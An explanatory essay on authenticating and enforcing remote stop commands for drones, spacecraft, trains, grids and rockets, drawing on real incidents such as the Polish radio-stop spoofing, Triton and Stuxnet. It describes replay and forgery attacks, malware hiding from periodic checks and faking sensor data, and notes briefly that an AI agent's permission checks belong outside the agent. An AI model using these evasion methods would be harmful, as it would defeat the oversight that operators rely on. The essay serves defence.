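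A separate confirmation would have helped Phobos 1 if it had described the command's effect. If the probe had replied "this will switch off attitude control" and waited for a second command before acting, a controller would very likely have noticed the mistake. If the probe had only sent the characters back, they would have matched the ground computer's faulty copy, and the controller might have approved them. For Viking 1, the reply would have had to list the memory the update was about to overwrite.

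A fourth option is to give a risky change a time limit, as with a lease. The spacecraft stores its old settings and returns to them unless it receives a signal from Earth within, say, a day. Viking 1 could have recovered its pointing data this way. Phobos 1 could have restarted its thrusters, if the limit was shorter than its battery life.

These conclusions are inferred from the reported causes, not tested. Nobody could examine either spacecraft afterwards, and a defence that looks obvious once the mistake is known might not have caught a slightly different one.

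Simulation and confirmation take time, so they are better suited to commands that start or change something than to an urgent stop. The delivery vehicle should obey the first intact and genuine "stop" it receives, and ask for confirmation before it drives again. This works because a mistaken stop usually delays the vehicle by only a few minutes. But stopping a rocket means destroying it, and in 2017 bad tracking data led safety officials to destroy an Electron rocket that was flying normally.

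## How does a machine know that a command is genuine?

A check value such as the CRC doesn't protect against forgery, because a forger can calculate a valid one for any command. A longer check value doesn't help, because the forger can calculate it as easily as the control room can.

Some operators have kept their message formats secret instead. *Developing a CCSDS compliant platform*, a paper on securing satellite links, criticises commercial space companies for relying on this secrecy. Every manual and every unit sold can reveal part of the format, and changing the format means changing the equipment. A key is a much smaller secret, and its owner can replace it without redesigning the machine.

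### What a signed drone command contains

Many drones exchange messages with their ground stations in a format called MAVLink. In version 2, the sender can add 13 bytes that show where a message came from. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes the procedure. Before the flight, the operator generates a 32-byte secret key and copies it to the drone over a secure connection, such as a USB cable. For each command, the ground station then does the following:

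1. It writes the command with its ordinary CRC.
2. It adds a link number and a timestamp, which counts in steps of 10 microseconds from the start of 2015.
3. It puts the key in front of all this and feeds the whole row into SHA-256, a public function that turns data of any length into a 256-bit number.
4. It sends the message with the first 48 bits of that number, but without the key.

As a formula, with + joining the parts end to end:

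code = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + payload + CRC + link number + timestamp)

The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and discards the message if the result differs from the 48-bit value sent with it. MAVLink calls this value a signature, but it is a message authentication code because both ends use the same key.

A forger without the key has to guess the code. Each guess has about a 1 in 280 trillion (2⁴⁸) chance of being right, so at 1,000 guesses a second, the first success would take about 8,900 years on average. This assumes a random key, but MAVLink also lets users derive the key from a typed phrase, and a short phrase is far easier to guess.

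With a shared key, every machine that can check a command can also produce one. If 500 vehicles hold the same key, a thief who extracts it from one vehicle can command the other 499. A digital signature in the strict sense avoids this. The control room signs with a private key, and the vehicles hold only a public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. These signatures make messages longer. A common type takes up 64 bytes, compared with six for MAVLink's code.

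### Why a recording fails

An attacker who can't forge a "resume" command can still record a genuine one and transmit it later. The recording carries a correct code, so the drone needs the timestamp to reject it. Under MAVLink's rules, the drone discards a signed message if the code is wrong, the timestamp is earlier than that of the last message from the same sender on the same link, or the timestamp is more than a minute behind the drone's own time.

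Suppose the operator sends "resume" at 14:00:00 and "hold position" at 14:00:20, and the attacker plays back the "resume" at 14:00:30. The recording has a correct code and is less than a minute old, but the drone discards it because its timestamp is earlier than that of the "hold position" command. If the attacker changes the timestamp, the code no longer matches.

Read literally, MAVLink's rule rejects a message only if its timestamp is smaller than that of the newest message so far, so it would accept an exact copy of that newest message. The copy does no harm if repeating the command has no further effect, but a careful programmer also rejects equal timestamps.

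A drone may have both Wi-Fi and a slower long-range radio, so messages sent in one order can arrive in another. The drone therefore keeps a separate timestamp for each combination of sender and link. MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)* tells programmers to store these timestamps in one record that all links share, because otherwise an attacker could record a message on one link and replay it on another. By default, the record has room for 16 combinations. Once it is full, the software rejects messages from any new combination, even an urgent stop order from a spare ground station with the right key.

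### Restarting with the wrong time

The drone can reject old messages only if it keeps track of the time. If its clock restarted at zero, every recording would look new. MAVLink therefore recommends saving the time at least once a minute and, on restart, using the saved time or the system clock, whichever is later. The saved time may be a minute old, and the drone accepts messages up to a minute older than its clock, so an attacker could replay only messages recorded in the last two minutes before the power went off. Once the drone gets the time from navigation satellites, it rejects those too.

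In practice the gap can be much larger. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* explains that the PX4 autopilot saves the time when somebody installs a key and during an orderly shutdown, but most people turn a drone off by pulling out the battery. At the next start, the saved time is therefore typically that of the key's installation. If that was three months ago, the drone could accept a command recorded at any time since, until a newer message or another time source corrects the clock. Installing a new key before the flight closes the gap, because the old recordings then carry the wrong code.

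A clock set too far ahead can make a drone reject a genuine stop command. When a MAVLink drone receives a correctly signed message with a later time than its own, it adopts that time. If one ground station's clock is a year ahead, a single message from it makes correctly timed messages from other stations look a year old, so the drone rejects them. The other stations usually recover by adopting the later time from the drone's own messages. If the link only carries messages to the drone, they can't do this, and the drone keeps rejecting their commands.

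A machine without a reliable clock can instead send a random number and accept only a command whose code includes it. A recording of an earlier command fails this check because it can't contain a number the machine has just generated. But the exchange requires a full round trip, which takes a fraction of a second for a nearby drone and 37 hours for Voyager 2.

### Counting commands to a spacecraft

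The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), where space agencies agree on common data formats, published its Space Data Link Security protocol in 2015. ISO published the same protocol as an international standard, *Space data and information transfer systems* (2016). The protocol adds a security header before the data and a trailer after it. The header identifies a "security association", a stored agreement on which key and method to use, and can carry a sequence number. The trailer carries the message authentication code.

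The sequence numbers prevent replay, according to the European Space Agency (ESA), and unlike MAVLink's timestamps, they don't require a clock. *spacedls*, an open-source version of the protocol documented on Docs.rs, rejects any number that is equal to or below the current one, or too far above it. Without the upper limit, if a software fault on the ground sent the highest possible number, the receiver would treat every later command as old.

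The upper limit can also block genuine commands. Suppose a spacecraft has accepted command 1,000 and allows a jump of up to 100. Its receiver fails, and it misses the next 150 commands. When the receiver is working again, controllers send command 1,151, which the spacecraft rejects even though they hold the right key. The controllers then need a second security association with its own counter, or a procedure for resetting the first. CCSDS added procedures for managing keys and security associations in 2020.

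Two correctly working programs can also produce different codes for the same command if they arrange the bytes differently. *Finalizing the CCSDS Space-Data Link Layer Security Protocol*, by Fischer, Aguilar-Sanchez and colleagues, describes how space agencies tested their separate versions against each other to catch such differences.

*scsp URI and SCSP* (2026), an IETF draft proposal without formal standing, states that many older, commercial and small spacecraft still use unauthenticated links.

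### A stop signal without a key

Polish trains have an emergency function called radio-stop, which halts every train using the same radio channel. Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways*, citing Wired, reports that the radio system has neither encryption nor authentication.

In August 2023 several people seem to have taken advantage of this. At about 23:30 on 25 August, a false signal stopped more than 20 trains near Szczecin, and traffic resumed at around 02:00, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. Officials cited in Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) counted nearly 100 stopped or delayed trains in at least four regions by the following Monday.

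Police arrested two men, aged 24 and 29, and accused them of sending the signal three times on Sunday morning. One was a serving police officer. Railway staff also reportedly heard the Russian national anthem on their radios, but a cybersecurity website described the incidents as most likely a prank, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023) reports that false signals stopped another 25 trains that Tuesday, after the arrests.

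The lasting remedy is to replace the radio system, since arrests leave it unchanged. Poland was already planning to move most of its railway radio to the digital GSM-R system by 2025.

Yaniv Mallet of Cylus, a railway security company, argues in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* that the designers of the old system treated a stopped train as the safe outcome and did not plan for someone stopping many trains on purpose.

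### The brake link on American freight trains

A long American freight train has a radio device on its last wagon that reports to the locomotive and can apply the brakes at the rear. The locomotive normally controls the brakes by changing the air pressure in a pipe that runs the length of the train, but a blockage can keep that change from reaching the rear wagons. This happened in February 1996 on Cajon Pass in California, where a train ran away downhill and two crew members died. US regulators later required the two-way radio link on most such trains.

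In July 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a warning about the radio link between the head and end of a train, under the number CVE-2025-1727. According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025), the protocol relies on a checksum, so an outsider with suitable radio equipment can forge brake commands. A forged command could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. By September 2025 CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw.

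The railways had known about it for a long time. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* reports that Neil Smith, one of the two researchers CISA credits, found it in 2012 and later learned that somebody had reported it in 2005. In a post on X, Smith wrote that the Association of American Railroads (AAR), which maintains the protocol, had wanted proof from real trains, which was dangerous to provide. He believes an attacker could work from far away with equipment costing less than $500, but CISA's Chris Butera argues that an attack requires access to the railway line, specialised equipment and detailed knowledge, which makes widespread attacks unlikely.

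No quick fix is available. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, plans no software fix for its devices because the fault lies in the shared protocol. The AAR has chosen a new radio standard, IEEE 802.16t, for the next generation of equipment. Ondas (2025), which helped develop the standard and hopes to sell the equipment, estimates that railways will have to upgrade more than 25,000 locomotives and about 45,000 rear devices. It expected the upgrades to begin in 2026. In its announcement, Ondas promises better security over the air but doesn't explain how a rear device will verify a brake command.

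About 70,000 devices need upgrading, so most trains probably still use the old link in late 2026. The locomotive and the rear device have to use the same protocol, so a new device can work with older locomotives only if it still accepts old messages, which leaves it open to forgery.

Manufacturers can act faster when the fix is in their own product. The Trucker's *NMFTA research finds Bendix EC80 safety recalls also address critical cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that safety recalls of a heavy-truck controller also closed security holes that attackers could have used wirelessly. NMFTA, a trucking association, wants manufacturers to tell fleets when a recall also fixes security holes, so that fleets can judge how urgent it is.

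### Cranes that a stranger could stop

In January 2019 the security company Trend Micro published a study of the handheld radio controls that workers use to operate cranes and other heavy machines. Its researchers examined products from seven manufacturers and ran tests at working sites. They described five kinds of attack, including replaying recorded commands and pairing a machine with an unauthorised controller.

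Several of the products used fixed codes, so a recorded command remained valid. US government warnings about three of them listed forged commands and a load held in a permanent "stop" state among the possible results. In the second case, the operator's controller still works, but the machine keeps receiving and obeying stop orders.

The manufacturers of these three products released corrected software. Each machine remains exposed until someone installs the update, and such equipment can stay in service for decades.

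### Should a stop need authentication?

These cases are a strong reason to authenticate every order, including a stop. But each check adds a way for a genuine stop to fail. *Mavlink signing / autopilot doesn't pass on signed broadcast messages from onboard computers*, a post on a drone forum, reports that a ground station and an onboard computer stopped receiving each other's messages after a user turned on signing in the autopilot between them, although all three used the same key. The user suspected that the ground station's software applied the timestamp rule to the whole link instead of to each sender. This is one user's report, but a stop order could be lost in the same way.

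Whether a railway should authenticate radio stop commands depends on how many forged stops authentication would prevent and how many genuine ones it would block. As a rough example, suppose a railway sends ten genuine stops a year, and authentication would block one in 1,000 because of an expired key or a wrong clock, which is one a century. If forgers would otherwise halt 20 trains on one night every two years, authentication would prevent 50 such attacks in that century. But if badly managed keys block one stop in 50, authentication would block 20 genuine stops over the same period, and any of those failures could lead to deaths.

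The railway can measure how often its keys fail, but not how often people will send false stops, because that rate changes once the method becomes known. In Poland, the false signals spread from one area to several regions within four days.

The need to authenticate a stop command also depends on how many machines it can halt and from how far away. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, but they have to stand next to it and can halt only that escalator. A radio signal can halt dozens of trains, and the sender may be out of sight. For a public vehicle, an unauthenticated button on the outside is therefore much easier to justify than an unauthenticated radio command.

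Stopping must also be reasonably safe, so a drone in flight should not accept an unauthenticated command to stop its motors. The PX4 autopilot has message signing off by default. When a user turns it on for all links, PX4 rejects unsigned stop commands and accepts only a few kinds of unsigned message, such as collision warnings and reports on the radio link.

Another edition of the PX4 page adds heartbeats to these exceptions so that systems can find each other. Unsigned heartbeats are reasonable for that purpose, but a designer who uses heartbeats to renew a lease should require them to be signed. Otherwise an outsider could keep renewing a permission after the operator has stopped.

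In Europe's ETCS rail signalling, trains normally verify a message authentication code on what the radio block centre sends, but the designers left the code off high-priority emergency stop messages. Joeri de Ruiter, Richard Thomas and Tom Chothia analysed the protocol in 2016 and found that an attacker could therefore forge one.

### Easy to stop, hard to restart

A common compromise is to accept a stop on weaker evidence than a "go". Factory emergency stops work this way. Anyone can press the button, but resetting it only permits a restart, and someone still has to start the machine with a separate command. For the delivery vehicle, the rules could look like this:

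| What the vehicle receives | If it is a "stop" | If it is a "go" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code, newer than the last order | Obey | Obey |
| Correct code, but the vehicle has lost its clock and counter | Obey | Refuse |
| Correct code, older than the last order | Refuse | Refuse |
| Wrong code or none | Slow down and alert the control room | Refuse |

The second row protects against a restart at a bad moment. An attacker can replay a recorded "stop" to halt the vehicle, but can't make it drive. The last row limits a forger to slowing the vehicle down, but the vehicle also responds more slowly to a genuine stop whose code has been damaged.

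The main harm from a forged stop is the work of restarting. If a dispatcher needs ten minutes to check and release each of 20 trains, the last one leaves after more than three hours, and the forger can send another stop as soon as the first train moves. Staff who deal with false stops every day may also start to ignore the signal or switch off the receiver, which would cause a genuine stop to fail.

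A separate key that can only stop machines reduces this problem. A railway could give one to each track worker, which would let many people halt a train without letting outsiders do so. Someone who steals a key can use it to delay trains but not to move them, and the railway can identify the key from its log and revoke it. However, the railway has to issue thousands of small transmitters, keep them charged and replace them, and a passer-by who sees a child on the track still needs another way to raise the alarm.

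### When someone steals the commander's key

Suppose a thief copies the key for a drone that is already in the air. The drone cannot distinguish the thief's commands from the operator's, so each can override the other. The PX4 autopilot accepts a new key only over USB, so the thief can't lock the operator out by radio, but the operator has to wait until the drone lands to lock out the thief.

Engineers can't retrieve a spacecraft to install a new key, so they must store spares on board before launch. They can also store a master key that is valid only for changing the others, and keep the ground copy away from the computers that send everyday commands. If someone steals key 1, the operators send "switch to key 2" with a code made from the master key. The spacecraft must record the change permanently and never return to a lower key number, as with a fencing token, because otherwise a restart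 could make the stolen key valid again.

The order to switch keys is itself a revocation, and it can't reach a machine that is out of contact with its owner. Someone who has stolen a key may have a better connection than the owner, for example by standing near a drone that has flown behind a hill. Only a limit already stored on the machine, such as an expiry time, can then end the stolen key's authority. If each key expires after 24 hours and the thief copies one six hours into its life, the copy works for another 18 hours. Expiry requires a clock that keeps time through restarts, because a machine whose clock resets to last week will accept keys that have expired since then.

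Keys that expire can also lock out the owner. If a probe's keys last one week and it loses contact for two, it will reject every routine command when contact returns. The master key therefore has to outlast the longest loss of contact the operators expect, which makes it more valuable to a thief. To limit the damage from a stolen key, the designer can require two keys, stored in different places, for any irreversible command.

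If the engineers stored no spare key, the operators can still send a new one by radio, but they would have to encrypt it with the stolen key, so the thief could read it.

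## What if the machine or its safety system no longer obeys?

A stop order can be genuine, recent and intact and still have no effect if the equipment that should carry it out has failed or somebody has altered that equipment. Keys and check values protect the order only until the machine accepts it. Sometimes the operators can't see that the machine has stopped obeying.

### A satellite that went on transmitting

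On 5 April 2010, the television satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to commands from its owner, Intelsat. It kept relaying any signal it received in its frequency band while it drifted east along the equator, past other satellites that used the same frequencies.

Intelsat and the manufacturer, Orbital Sciences, sent the satellite 150,000 to 200,000 commands in nearly four weeks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Satellite goes rogue, threatens other spacecraft*. They then transmitted a stronger signal to overload the power system and force a shutdown, but The Space Review's *Dealing with Galaxy 15* (2010) reports that this failed too. That many retries would overcome almost any unreliable link, but here every attempt failed for the same reason, a fault in the satellite's command unit.

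Intelsat officials told SpaceNews that a static discharge had upset the unit's software, and they ruled out solar activity as the cause. NASA describes reports that electrons from Earth's outer radiation belt had charged the satellite's surface.

The last safeguard was a physical limit. Galaxy 15 held its orientation with spinning wheels that could absorb only a certain amount of momentum. Once they reached that limit, the satellite would turn away from the Sun and run out of power. Intelsat expected this by the summer, but it took until December. *Build-up of static electricity turned satellite into zombie* (Clark, 2011) dates the reset that ended the interference to 17 December. Intelsat's statement, in SpaceRef's *Galaxy 15 Status Update*, says the battery drained completely on 23 December and the command unit reset "as it was designed to do". The satellite accepted commands again soon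 afterwards.

Satellite operators had to manage 15 close passes in the meantime, mostly by rerouting signals. They largely succeeded, although *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident* (Weeden, 2011) records a brief outage in a US weather data feed on 6 December.

Intelsat then updated the software so that Galaxy 15 would turn off its transmitting equipment after 21 days without certain commands. The satellite stopped responding on 10 August 2022, recovered on the 14th, and failed again a day later. Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat loses control of broadcast satellite after geomagnetic storm* (2022) quotes a company filing that predicted an automatic shutdown on 31 August if no command arrived by then, and the transmissions did end that day.

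Accounts differ on what ended the uncontrolled transmissions. Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat turns off broadcast payload for wayward Galaxy 15 satellite* credits the company, while Seradata's *Galaxy 15 payload shuts itself down* credits the automatic cut-off. The cut-off seems more likely, because Intelsat had lost its command link and 31 August was exactly 21 days after the first failure. The shutdown limited the transmissions to three weeks, compared with more than eight months in 2010. But SpaceNews (2022) reported that the satellite kept drifting, so operators still had to coordinate to avoid collisions.

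### Substations beyond remote control

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) reports that the companies believed the attackers had obtained valid login details beforehand. The attackers used remote access to open the breakers, the large switches that disconnect power lines, and the breakers responded as designed.

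SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports that the attackers locked operators out of their workstations and wiped computers, so the operators couldn't close the breakers again from the control room as they normally would. The attackers also corrupted the firmware (built-in software) of the converters that passed commands from the computer network to the substation equipment, so even an operator with a working computer could no longer send commands to those substations.

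Peterson (2016), in *Project Basecamp Foreshadows Ukraine Bad Firmware Upload*, adds that the bad firmware had overwritten the function for loading new firmware. The companies therefore probably had to replace the converters before they could control the substations remotely again.

The companies restored power within hours by switching to manual operation, which didn't depend on the converters. They were still working under constraints when the US account appeared two months later. That account relies on interviews with staff at the affected organisations, because the investigators could not independently review the technical evidence.

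A grid whose operators had given up manual controls to save money would have had no such fallback. Manual operation also requires staff who know the equipment and can travel to it, which is harder to arrange if an attack affects hundreds of substations at once.

### The controller meant to shut a plant down

Many chemical plants have a second set of controllers, called a safety instrumented system, that shuts the plant down if the ordinary controls fail to keep it safe. In 2017 attackers targeted such a system at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East.

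Their malware, Triton, altered the firmware in the working memory of safety controllers made by Schneider Electric. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) states that this gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system. They could have prevented it from shutting the plant down in an emergency, in which case the stop would have failed at the enforcement point. Such a failure is hard to notice in advance because a safety controller rarely has to intervene.

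In August 2017, bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several of the controllers detected, and the plant automatically entered a safe state. The investigation of the shutdown then exposed the attack. The fail-safe design deserves some credit, because it stopped the plant in response to an unexplained internal error. But malware without those bugs might have remained in place until a real emergency.

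Schneider Electric fixed the vulnerability in a controller version released in June 2018. Nearly four years later, the FBI warned that older versions were still in use.

### Normal readings during the damage

The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, attacked uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Control Global's *Unlearned lessons from Stuxnet* distinguishes two attacks, one that changed the centrifuges' speed and one that raised the pressure inside them. Both misled the operators by replaying old data.

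According to a technical description reproduced by Quotables (2018), the malware recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, then replayed them in a loop while it interfered with the process. The control room screens and alarm software therefore showed normal operation. The plant's legitimate control program kept running, but it too was responding to the recording.

The stop process failed at its first step because the operators had no reason to order a stop. If they had ordered one for some other reason, they would have had to use the same false readings to judge whether it had worked.

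No alarm at the Natanz plant is known to have revealed the attack. A security company in Belarus found the malware on a customer's computers, and outside analysts then worked out its purpose. Public accounts don't establish when the plant's operators understood what was happening, or how they removed the malware.

In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017), the best-known technical analysis of the Stuxnet attack, Langner criticises companies that responded mainly with isolated networks, antivirus programs and security updates. He takes this as a sign that they had not understood how the attack worked. None of these measures would reveal a false reading once malware was inside the controller.

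### A second way to stop

A separate stop path can work when the main controller doesn't. It should share no software, power supply or network with that controller, because a single fault in a shared part can disable both.

Suppose the delivery vehicle's main computer fails to carry out one stop order in 100, and a separate radio receiver wired to the brakes fails once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 100,000 stops. But if both act through the same brake valve, and that valve sticks once in 5,000 stops, it adds 20 failures per 100,000 stops, bringing the total to 21. Making the receiver ten times more reliable would reduce the total only to 20.1, so the money would be better spent on a second valve.

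In a factory, the second path can be a wire that carries current through the closed contacts of every emergency-stop button. The current holds a power switch closed. Pressing any button or breaking the wire interrupts the current, so the switch opens and disconnects the motor. Nobody can change this circuit over a network, because it contains no software.

The circuit can still fail. The motor current can weld the contacts of the power switch together, so designers often put two switches in series and block a restart if either one hasn't opened. Two wires can also touch and bypass a button. A second circuit through the same buttons guards against this if the equipment compares the two circuits and treats any difference as a fault.

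A wire can't reach a moving vehicle or a satellite, so these need a separate receiver or a timer. Galaxy 15's 21-day timer is only partly independent because Intelsat added it as a software update, which relies on some of the satellite's own electronics. It worked in 2022 because the fault left those electronics intact.

For the same reason, a rocket's destruct system should be separate from its flight computer, and an AI agent's permission checks should run outside the agent's own program.

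### Checking the firmware before it runs

Signed firmware would have directly addressed the attack on the Ukrainian converters. The manufacturer signs each release, and the device does not install anything without a valid signature, even if an attacker has logged in as an administrator.

The device also needs a way to recover from damaged firmware. A small program in permanent memory can survive the damage and load a signed replacement. The attackers' firmware removed the Ukrainian converters' means of reloading, so either the converters lacked this protection or the attackers got around it.

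Secure start-up repeats the check every time the device is turned on. The program in permanent memory verifies the next program before running it, and that program verifies the one after it, until the whole system is running. If a check fails, the device stops or loads a stored backup. But if a substation converter does not start, the operators are as cut off as they would be if its firmware were corrupted.

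An old release with a known security hole still has a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall it. To prevent this, the device can treat version numbers like fencing tokens and refuse any release with a lower number than the one installed. But if the newest release is faulty, the owner can't go back to the previous one and has to wait for the manufacturer to sign a corrected version.

These checks would not have prevented the power cuts in Ukraine, because the attackers opened the breakers with genuine software. They might not have stopped Triton either, since secure start-up checks a program only before it runs and Triton changed firmware already in working memory. Restarting from verified firmware should remove such a change, but a safety controller may run for years between restarts.

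Many older devices have no signature check and may never get one. CISA's *IRZ RUH2 3G Firmware Overwrite Vulnerability (Update A)* (2016) describes a communication device whose firmware an attacker could overwrite remotely. The manufacturer had discontinued the device and no longer supported it, so owners could only isolate or replace it.

### Verifying a distant machine's software

Remote attestation lets the control room check which software a machine has loaded. It usually works as follows:

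1. The control room sends the machine a random number, which rules out a replayed answer.
2. A protected chip in the machine retrieves the fingerprints of the programs loaded since start-up. A fingerprint is a short value that changes if any part of a program changes.
3. The chip signs the fingerprints and the random number with a key that the machine's other software can't read.
4. The control room verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved programs.

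A correct answer shows which programs the machine loaded, but those programs can contain mistakes. Fingerprints taken at start-up also don't show later changes to working memory, such as those Triton made. Some systems measure memory repeatedly while they run, which shortens the time a change can go unnoticed. But if the checks are hourly, malware that arrives just after one still has almost an hour before the next. Malware that can predict the checks may also remove itself before each one and return afterwards.

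A wrong answer during attestation shows the control room that it can't trust the vehicle's computer, but it doesn't stop the vehicle, and the control room may have no way to do that without the computer. Combining attestation with a lease helps close this gap. The control room renews the vehicle's permission to drive only after a correct answer, and a separate brake controller stops the vehicle if the permission expires. If the main computer enforced the lease, altered software could ignore it.

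This arrangement also stops vehicles whose answers are late or whose software is newer than the control room's list. An operator who forgets to update the list before a software release could stop a whole fleet.

### Feedback from a second sensor

Attestation can't show whether the vehicle has stopped, so the operator needs a measurement that doesn't pass through the vehicle's main computer. At a plant like Natanz, a separate pressure gauge wired to its own display could have shown that the recorded values were false. A second gauge connected to the same controller would have been far less useful, because the malware could have replaced both readings. Control Global's commentary on Stuxnet criticizes defenders for still neglecting the security of the sensors.

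Repetition can also reveal a replayed recording. The last digits of a real pressure reading fluctuate constantly, so an identical pattern every 21 seconds would be a clear sign of a replay. A more careful attacker could add random variations to hide the repetition.

The operators could test for this by opening a valve slightly at a random moment and checking that the pressure changes by the predicted amount shortly afterwards. An old recording can't contain that response. An attacker could fake it with an accurate simulation of the plant, but that would take much more knowledge of the plant than replaying a recording. The test also disturbs production, and it can't work if the malware blocks the command to the valve and fakes the response.

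For the delivery vehicle, the second sensor could be a satellite tracker with its own battery and mobile connection. If the tracker's position can be wrong by up to 3 m in any direction, two readings from a stationary vehicle can be 6 m apart. A vehicle creeping forward at 0.5 m/s may then travel for 24 seconds, covering 12 m, before the operator can be sure it is moving. This is too slow to protect a repair crew standing close to the bumper.

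A separate wheel sensor responds faster, but it reads zero if the wheels lock and the vehicle slides on ice. The crew could wait until both sensors indicate a standstill. If the sensors disagree, the operator should assume the vehicle is still moving, even though one broken sensor can then keep the crew waiting at the roadside.

### A key left in the wrong position

The safety controllers that Triton attacked had a key switch that, in the "run" position, was supposed to make them refuse new programs. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, citing the security company Dragos, reports that the switch was in the "program" position during the attack. Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* says the "run" position would have prevented the reprogramming.

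Such a switch is valuable because a remote attacker can't turn a key, but it is inconvenient for the same reason. Staff who want to change a program have to walk to the cabinet, turn the key, and remember to turn it back, unless they leave it in "program" all the time.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) recommends removing the key and showing an alarm on the operators' screens whenever the switch is in the "program" position. The FBI gives similar advice about the alarm and also recommends auditing the keys regularly.

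The alarm has to reach someone before an attack, because turning the key back afterwards may be too late. CISA's *HatMan* (2017), an analysis of the same malware under another name, found that an attacker could use the altered functions whatever the position of the switch. If a switch only signals its position to the software, it can't stop software that ignores the signal.

A stronger switch physically disconnects the signal that lets the controller write to its program memory, so altered software can't reconnect it. But every running controller needs some working memory that it can write to, and Triton changed firmware in that memory. The switch can therefore protect the stored copy, which a restart can reload, but not everything the controller is running.

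### One workstation for both systems

Control and safety systems can have separate controllers, cables and power supplies and still depend on the same maintenance equipment. If one laptop configures both, an attacker who takes it over can reprogram the control system to create a dangerous pressure and the safety system to ignore it. A technician who loads the wrong settings into both by mistake can produce the same result.

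The attack on the petrochemical plant followed this pattern fairly closely. An official at Schneider Electric told Dark Reading (*Schneider Electric*) that an attacker needed access to the safety network, control of a workstation on it, and a controller in "program" mode. The plant had connected the safety system to its operations network, against recommended practice, so the attackers could move from the office computers through that network to the safety system. Each of these conditions makes ordinary maintenance easier.

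Backup power failed the same test in Ukraine. It could supply electricity without the grid, but at least some of it had a remote management interface, which the attackers who caused the outage reportedly used to schedule the disconnection of backup supplies for servers.

An engineer can test a claim that two systems are independent by listing, for each one, the people who can change or disable it and the computers, accounts and suppliers involved. Anyone or anything on both lists could disable both systems. For example, two brake controllers from different brands may run the same supplier's firmware, or one administrator's password may give access to both.

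The FBI advises operators to keep safety engineering workstations off every network except the safety network. If other computers need data from the safety system, the FBI recommends a unidirectional gateway, which lets data out but no commands in. CISA advises enforcing "monitoring only" access with hardware rather than software permissions, because an attacker with enough privileges can change software permissions.

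SANS and E-ISAC recommend that remote connections disconnect automatically after a set period, much as a lease expires. They also suggest restricting each workstation to one area of the grid, so that an attacker who captures the workstation for the east can't open breakers in the west. The restriction doesn't help if the same login works on both workstations.

Separation makes maintenance slower and more expensive. A supplier can't repair an isolated safety controller remotely, and a technician may have to travel for hours to install an urgent security update. The technician usually brings the update on a USB drive or a laptop, and Stuxnet could spread on USB drives. The FBI therefore recommends scanning every drive first, though a scanner may miss malware it doesn't recognise.

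The delivery company faces the same choice in its depot. If one tablet can update both the main computer and the emergency brake receiver, a bad update can disable both overnight. A second tablet with its own login avoids this, as long as the technicians don't install the same faulty file from both.

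## Why can rockets be destroyed in flight but nuclear missiles not recalled?

A stray rocket can reach a town within minutes, and its flight computer may be the part that has failed. Many rockets therefore carry a flight termination system, independent equipment whose only purpose is to end the flight. Test versions of nuclear missiles carry one too, but no public evidence shows that the United States has fitted one to any missile deployed with a nuclear warhead.

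### From the safety officer's switch to the explosive

In the traditional design, a safety officer on the ground makes the decision:

1. Tracking equipment shows the officer where the rocket is and where it would come down if its engines stopped.
2. If that point crosses a limit drawn before the launch, the officer sends an ARM command, and the equipment on the rocket prepares the explosive charges.
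3. The officer sends a TERMINATE command, and the charges fire.
4. The explosion cuts open the fuel tanks, or the casing if the fuel is solid, so that the engines can no longer push the rocket.

The order to destroy a rocket has two stages, so one garbled or mistaken command can't destroy it. On the Saturn V, the first command also shut down the engines. Kratos' *Flight Termination System*, a manufacturer's brochure, describes a ground station that sends such coded commands at 1,000 watts and can switch automatically to a spare transmitter. An older part of the FAA's launch rules, reproduced by the website CustomsMobile, includes air conditioning in the ground system if the transmitters depend on it.

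The current standard for equipment on the rocket is the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which US test ranges share. Under this standard, no single failure may block the system, or trigger it where that would put people at unacceptable risk. Each of the two chains from receiver to explosive has its own power source, cables and connectors, and designers mount the duplicates as far apart as they can, for example on opposite sides of the rocket. The chains may share a passive part such as an antenna. A failure elsewhere in the rocket must not disable the system. Termination must be irrevocable once it starts, because an engine that restarted halfway through could carry the rocket somewhere unplanned.

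The standard also requires a reliability of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence. To show this by testing alone, engineers would have to fire about 3,000 complete systems without a single failure. Because they can't destroy that many rockets, the council accepts the requirement as met if the designers follow its design rules, test the components thoroughly and check the whole system before flight. The 0.999 figure is therefore a prediction, and its accuracy depends on how well the engineers understand what the explosion will do to the rocket.

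The FAA doesn't require this level of reliability for every commercial launch. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) distinguishes "highly reliable" flight safety systems from those with "reduced reliability". The highly reliable systems are for flights where a failure could hurt more people.

### A computer in place of the officer

In 2017 a Falcon 9, built by the US company SpaceX, flew from Cape Canaveral with a termination system that could destroy the rocket without a human command. An onboard computer compares the rocket's position and speed with limits loaded before launch and fires the destruct charges if the rocket crosses one. According to O'Callaghan, a journalist writing in *Aerospace America*, a person typically takes three to five seconds to decide, while the computer takes milliseconds. A rocket moving at 2 km/s travels 6 to 10 km in the time a person takes.

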